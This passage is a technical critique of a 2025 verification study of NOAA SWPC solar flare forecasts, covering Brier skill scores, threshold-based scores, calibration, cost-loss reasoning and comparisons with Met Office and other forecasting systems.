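Perfect recalibration of the class frequencies would have given a BSS of about 0.20, so the forecasters did more than correct the overall level of the probabilities. The evidence comes from one fairly quiet year with 57 M-class flares, and the forecasts overlap because the Met Office issues four a day. But Barnes and colleagues also found little skill in unedited class frequencies, with a BSS of −0.06 for M-class flares within 12 hours.

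### Twenty-six years against simple baselines

Camporeale and Berger (2025), in *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)*, compared SWPC's forecasts with the flares on 9,828 days. M-class flares occurred on 2,021 of those days (20.6%) and X-class flares on 254 (2.6%). A conversation with a representative of the Dutch Ministry of Defence partly prompted the study. The ministry was using the forecast, assuming that somebody regularly verified it.

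Camporeale and Berger compared the forecast with several baselines that take almost no computation. Persistence predicts a flare if there was one of the same class the day before. The other baselines use two inputs, the number of days since the last flare and the sunspot number. "Climatology" is the flare frequency on past days with similar values of both. Naive Bayes and logistic regression turn the same inputs into probabilities, and a final baseline averages the others. Every month they retrained the models using only earlier data.

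The results for forecasts one day ahead were:

| Forecast | Brier score, M | ROC area, M | Heidke score at 50%, M | Highest PSS, M | ROC area, X | Heidke score at 50%, X | Highest PSS, X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWPC | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Climatology | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Persistence | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
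| Naive Bayes | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.77 | not given | 0.42 |
| Average of baselines | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.45 |

Camporeale and Berger conclude that SWPC does not outperform the baselines and that its forecasts are poorly calibrated, particularly for X-class flares. Their table fits the first conclusion badly, since SWPC has the best Brier score for M-class flares and the largest ROC area and highest PSS for both classes. The baselines match or beat it mainly on scores computed after the probabilities are converted to yes-or-no forecasts at a particular threshold.

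### Scores that need no threshold

Always forecasting the M-class base rate gives a Brier score of 0.206 × 0.794 = 0.163, so SWPC's BSS is 1 − 0.11 / 0.163, or about 0.33. Because the paper rounds to two decimals, the true value could be from 0.30 to 0.36. The average of the baselines has a BSS of about 0.27, climatology and logistic regression have 0.20, and persistence has −0.10. SWPC's advantage shrinks at longer lead times. Its BSS is about 0.27 for the second day and 0.20 for the third, when logistic regression has the same rounded Brier score.

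For X-class flares, the Brier scores are rounded too coarsely to show how much SWPC's forecast improves on the base rate. Forecasting the base rate gives a Brier score of 0.0252. SWPC's score is given as 0.02, so it could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.025, and its BSS anywhere from 0.01 to 0.40. Logistic regression's score is also given as 0.02. One more decimal place would narrow these ranges considerably, and anyone can compute it from the data and code Camporeale and Berger have published.

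The Brier skill score already allows for how rare flares are, and the ROC area does not depend on it. The reason they give for discounting these results therefore applies only to the raw Brier score, where a model that never predicts an X-class flare gets 0.026, which looks excellent because non-events dominate. SWPC's lead in ROC area over the average of baselines is only 0.01 for M-class flares and may be luck. Its lead of 0.07 for X-class flares is about five times the standard error of SWPC's own area if the days are independent. Flares cluster, so the true standard error is larger, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

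### What a 50% threshold rewards

The argument for using decision scores is that users have to act on the forecast. Camporeale and Berger note that NOAA's website gives no threshold for acting, so a typical user would choose 50%. At that threshold, SWPC detects only 8% of the days with X-class flares, while a persistence forecast detects 21%. They consider a forecast that misses so many dangerous days to be of limited use.

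A 50% threshold is right only for users with a cost–loss ratio of one half, and they would do better never to protect against X-class flares than to follow either SWPC or persistence. Over the 26 years, never protecting costs them the equivalent of 254 losses, following SWPC at 50% costs about 259, and following persistence costs about 328. Persistence is cheaper than SWPC's 50% rule only for users with ratios below roughly 16%, who should act on SWPC forecasts far below 50%. For users with a ratio of 5%, acting on every SWPC forecast of 5% or more costs about 181 losses, compared with 213 for persistence and 254 for never acting.

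The same rule produces a false alarm ratio of 93%. Camporeale and Berger say this greatly reduces the forecast's practical value, and for some users it does. But a user whose protection costs a twentieth of the loss it prevents gains on average as long as fewer than 95% of the alarms are false.

Two of the scores that favour the baselines, F1 and the critical success index, always rank forecasts in the same order, so they should not count as separate evidence. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of yes forecasts that were right. The critical success index, which Gilbert applied to Finley's tornado forecasts in 1884, equals F1 / (2 − F1), which increases with F1.

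The published tables also don't show the highest Heidke score SWPC could reach. A calibrated X-class forecast with a highest Heidke score of 0.2 would reach it at a threshold of about 12%. Camporeale and Berger tried two other thresholds. SWPC scored 0.12 at 50% and 0.09 at 5%, the threshold that maximised PSS. Both scores were below the 0.19 for persistence, but SWPC might score higher at 10% or 15%.

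### Why the best thresholds are 20% and 5%

SWPC's one-day forecasts had their highest PSS at a threshold of 0.20 for M-class flares and 0.05 for X-class flares. Camporeale and Berger expected a well-calibrated model to have its best threshold near 0.5, so they took 0.05 as a sign that the X-class forecasts were systematically under-confident.

By Kubo's theorem, a calibrated forecast has its highest PSS when the threshold equals the base rate, which here is 0.206 for M-class flares and 0.026 for X-class flares. SWPC's M-class threshold is almost exactly 0.206. For X-class flares, the forecasters choose from a fixed list of values, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and so on in steps of five. Saying yes above 2.6% is therefore the same as saying yes at 5% or higher, so a calibrated forecast should have a threshold of 0.05. Leka and colleagues, whom Camporeale and Berger cite, also write that the best threshold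 for PSS is usually close to the event rate.

Logistic regression's thresholds for forecasts one day ahead are 0.18 and 0.03, lower than SWPC's. Camporeale and Berger nevertheless call them "more moderate" and consider logistic regression better calibrated for that reason.

The X-class forecasts could pass this test without being calibrated. A best threshold of 5% implies only that flares followed the 5% forecasts at least 2.6% of the time and the 2% forecasts at most 2.6% of the time. Three days ahead, the M-class threshold was 15% instead of 20%, which suggests that flares followed the 15% forecasts at least 20% of the time. In the reliability diagram for the same lead time, flares followed the 80% forecasts only 60% of the time. Together these results suggest overconfidence, with forecasts too low at 15% and too high at 80%.

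### Where the X-class forecasts go wrong

In the reliability diagrams, M-class forecasts one day ahead are generally close to the diagonal. X-class forecasts above 20% tend to be too high at all three lead times, though the points are scattered because such forecasts are rare. Camporeale and Berger call this overconfidence but later say the X-class forecasts are under-confident, and the two statements are hard to reconcile.

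Their decision scores at two thresholds make it possible to divide the one-day forecasts into three groups and recover roughly how often a flare followed each:

| Class | Forecast | Days | Days with a flare | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1–15% | 5,900 | 280 | 5% |
| M | 20–45% | 2,200 | 670 | 30% |
| M | 50–95% | 1,700 | 1,070 | 62% |
| X | 1–2% | 6,600 | 18 | 0.3% |
| X | 5–45% | 3,200 | 216 | 7% |
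| X | 50–75% | 50 | 20 | 39% |

All three observed M-class frequencies lie within the range of the forecasts. X-class flares occurred on 39% of the days with forecasts of at least 50%, but there were so few of these days that the 95% interval runs from 27% to 53%. On its own, this is only weak evidence of overforecasting.

The clearest error is in the lowest forecasts. On two days out of three the centre gave a probability of 1% or 2%, which implies at least 66 flare days, but only 18 occurred. The forecasters could not state the true frequency of 0.3% because the lowest value on their list was 1%. Even if every X-class forecast had been the lowest value in its group, the forecasts would have added up to about 250 flare days, close to the 254 that occurred. Any forecast above its group's lowest value, such as 2%, 10% or 60%, raises that sum, so the forecasts were almost certainly too high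 overall.

The 1% minimum hardly affects the Brier score, but anyone with a cost–loss ratio between 0.3% and 1% would have had to protect themselves every day for 26 years. Astronauts working outside a spacecraft, the users Camporeale and Berger worry about most, may well be in that range. Forecasters could easily fix this by adding 0.2% and 0.5% to the list of probabilities they can issue.

Replacing the X-class forecasts with the three frequencies in the table would give a BSS of about 0.06 on the same days. The forecasts therefore contain some information about X-class flares, regardless of the BSS of the issued probabilities.

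### After a quiet month, and after a flare

Camporeale and Berger also tested the forecasts in two situations that matter for spaceflight. The first was the return of X-class flares after more than 30 days without one. Of the 7,058 days in this test, 66 had an X-class flare. Using the 5% threshold, SWPC detected 56 and missed 10, with 1,257 false alarms. They call the result concerning because a single missed flare could be fatal to an astronaut.

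This result is inadequate for a crew that can tolerate no misses, but it is among SWPC's better results in terms of skill. Flares followed 4.3% of the forecasts of 5% or more and 0.17% of the lower ones, a ratio of about 25. The PSS is 0.67, higher than for the whole record. A persistence forecast would have missed all 66 flares, because there had been no flare on the day before any of them.

The other test concerned the three days after an X-class flare, when a mission planner wants to know whether the danger has passed. Another X-class flare occurred on 151 of 765 such days, or 20%. SWPC's forecast was 5% or more on 726 of them, which Camporeale and Berger interpret as a strong bias towards over-warning. But when the true frequency is 20%, a calibrated forecaster should be above 5% on most days. With so many false alarms, 5% is a poor threshold for an all-clear in such a period. Judging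 whether the probabilities were too high would require comparing their average on those days with 20%, and the paper does not give that average.

### Which baseline to beat

The BSS of 0.33 overstates SWPC's skill. Flares are far more common near the peak of the Sun's roughly 11-year cycle, so a single base rate for 26 years is easy to beat. Suppose M-class flares occur on 5% of days in the quiet half of the record and on 36% in the active half. A forecaster who knows only which half a day falls in gets a BSS of 0.15.

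Shorter periods give a less flattering picture. Murray and colleagues scored SWPC and the Met Office from January 2014 to July 2016, when M-class flares occurred on about 20% of days, the same share as over the 26 years. The Brier skill scores were:

| Days ahead | SWPC | Met Office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 4 | not issued | −0.02 |

Neither office is clearly better. They are not independent either, because many Met Office forecasters train with SWPC and the two confer every day.

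One alternative is a base rate calculated over a recent period, so that it changes with solar activity. Sharpe and Murray (2018), in *Verification of Space Weather Forecasts issued by the Met Office*, identified the previous 120 days as a suitable period for flares. Leka and colleagues adopted this rate because a forecaster can know it in advance, unlike the base rate of the test period. In their own test it made little difference. It suits M-class flares better than X-class ones, because 120 days contain on average only about three days with an X-class flare. Often they contain none, and the baseline is then 0%.

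Camporeale and Berger's choice of baselines is a strength of their study, because logistic regression on recent flares and sunspots follows the solar cycle automatically. SWPC's one-day M-class forecast has a Brier score about 15% lower than the regression's, or between 8% and 22% lower allowing for rounding. By the third day the rounded scores are equal. Human forecasters improve moderately on a two-input formula for tomorrow, but hardly at all for the day after next and beyond. That seems a fairer summary than either a BSS of 0.33 or the claim that the forecast adds nothing.

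The average of baselines is a less convincing alternative for X-class flares. Its reported Brier score at the 50% threshold is 0.07, nearly three times that of always forecasting the base rate, which gives a BSS of about −1.8. The average includes persistence, which can only forecast 0% or 100%, and a naive Bayes model whose forecasts are often near those extremes. It can still produce useful yes-or-no forecasts, but its output is not reliable as a probability.

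### Other forecasting systems

Barnes and colleagues found in 2016 that no method was substantially better than the base rate for flares of class M and above. Their comparison also shows that decision scores are a poor guide to the quality of probabilities. Two methods for C-class flares had Appleman scores, which measure how far accuracy exceeds that of always predicting the more common outcome, of 0.23 and 0.24. Their Brier skill scores were 0.06 and 0.30. The method with the lower Brier skill score gave probabilities that were too high below about 60%, but with a high threshold this error has little effect on the Appleman score.

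The 2019 comparison by Leka and colleagues covered systems in daily use, including those of SWPC, the Met Office and NICT, on all 731 days of 2016 and 2017. Most systems had some skill, but none scored above 0.5 on every measure, and their ranking depended on the measure and the flare size. M-class flares or larger occurred on only 26 days, so the team estimated the uncertainty of a typical score at about 0.10 or more. X-class flares occurred on three days, which was too few to score the forecasts for them.

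At a threshold of 50%, most systems predicted fewer M-class days than occurred. Leka and colleagues call this underforecasting, but a calibrated forecast of a rare event does the same, because its probabilities seldom exceed 50%. They did not report each system's highest PSS across thresholds, because an operational forecaster has to choose the threshold before the test. They also report that the group disagreed about whether to apply yes-or-no scores to probability forecasts at all.

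Over-forecasting seems to be common when people make the final forecast. Sharpe and Murray found it in the Met Office's flare forecasts from April 2015 to October 2016, and Murray and colleagues found it mainly in forecasts above about 30%. In the year of edited forecasts, the best threshold was 17.5%, above the base rate of 9.5%, which by Kubo's theorem also suggests that the forecasts were too high. The best threshold before editing was 26.5%, so the forecasters had reduced the over-forecasting but not eliminated it. Removing the forecasters is probably not the solution, because Leka and colleagues report that their companion paper, *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods. III* (2019), found that systems did better with a human forecaster, and with information about earlier flares.

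### The forecast in 2026

SWPC still issues the same kind of forecast. On 25 October 2026, it gave probabilities for the next three days of 10%, 1% and 1% for M-class flares, and 1% each day for X-class flares (Newsroom America, *Solar Activity Stays Low as Forecasters Flag Slight Chance of M-Class Flare*, 2026). With only one numbered sunspot group on the Sun, the X-class figure was probably the lowest value SWPC issues rather than an estimate. SWPC does not appear to have published a reply to Camporeale and Berger.

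Researchers still mostly judge flare models by their yes-or-no forecasts. *Advances and Challenges in Solar Flare Prediction* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists PSS, F1, the Heidke score and the Matthews correlation as the generally preferred measures when flares are rare. All four require a threshold, so none of them tests calibration.

Camporeale and Berger recommend that forecasting offices combine several models, keep experienced forecasters involved and publish regular verifications. These recommendations are sound, even though the argument from the 50% threshold is not. In 2016, Met Office forecasters could already see their recent scores on an internal web page. A public version for SWPC would need to show the Brier score to at least four decimal places, a baseline that varies with the solar cycle, and the number of flares that followed each forecast value on the list.
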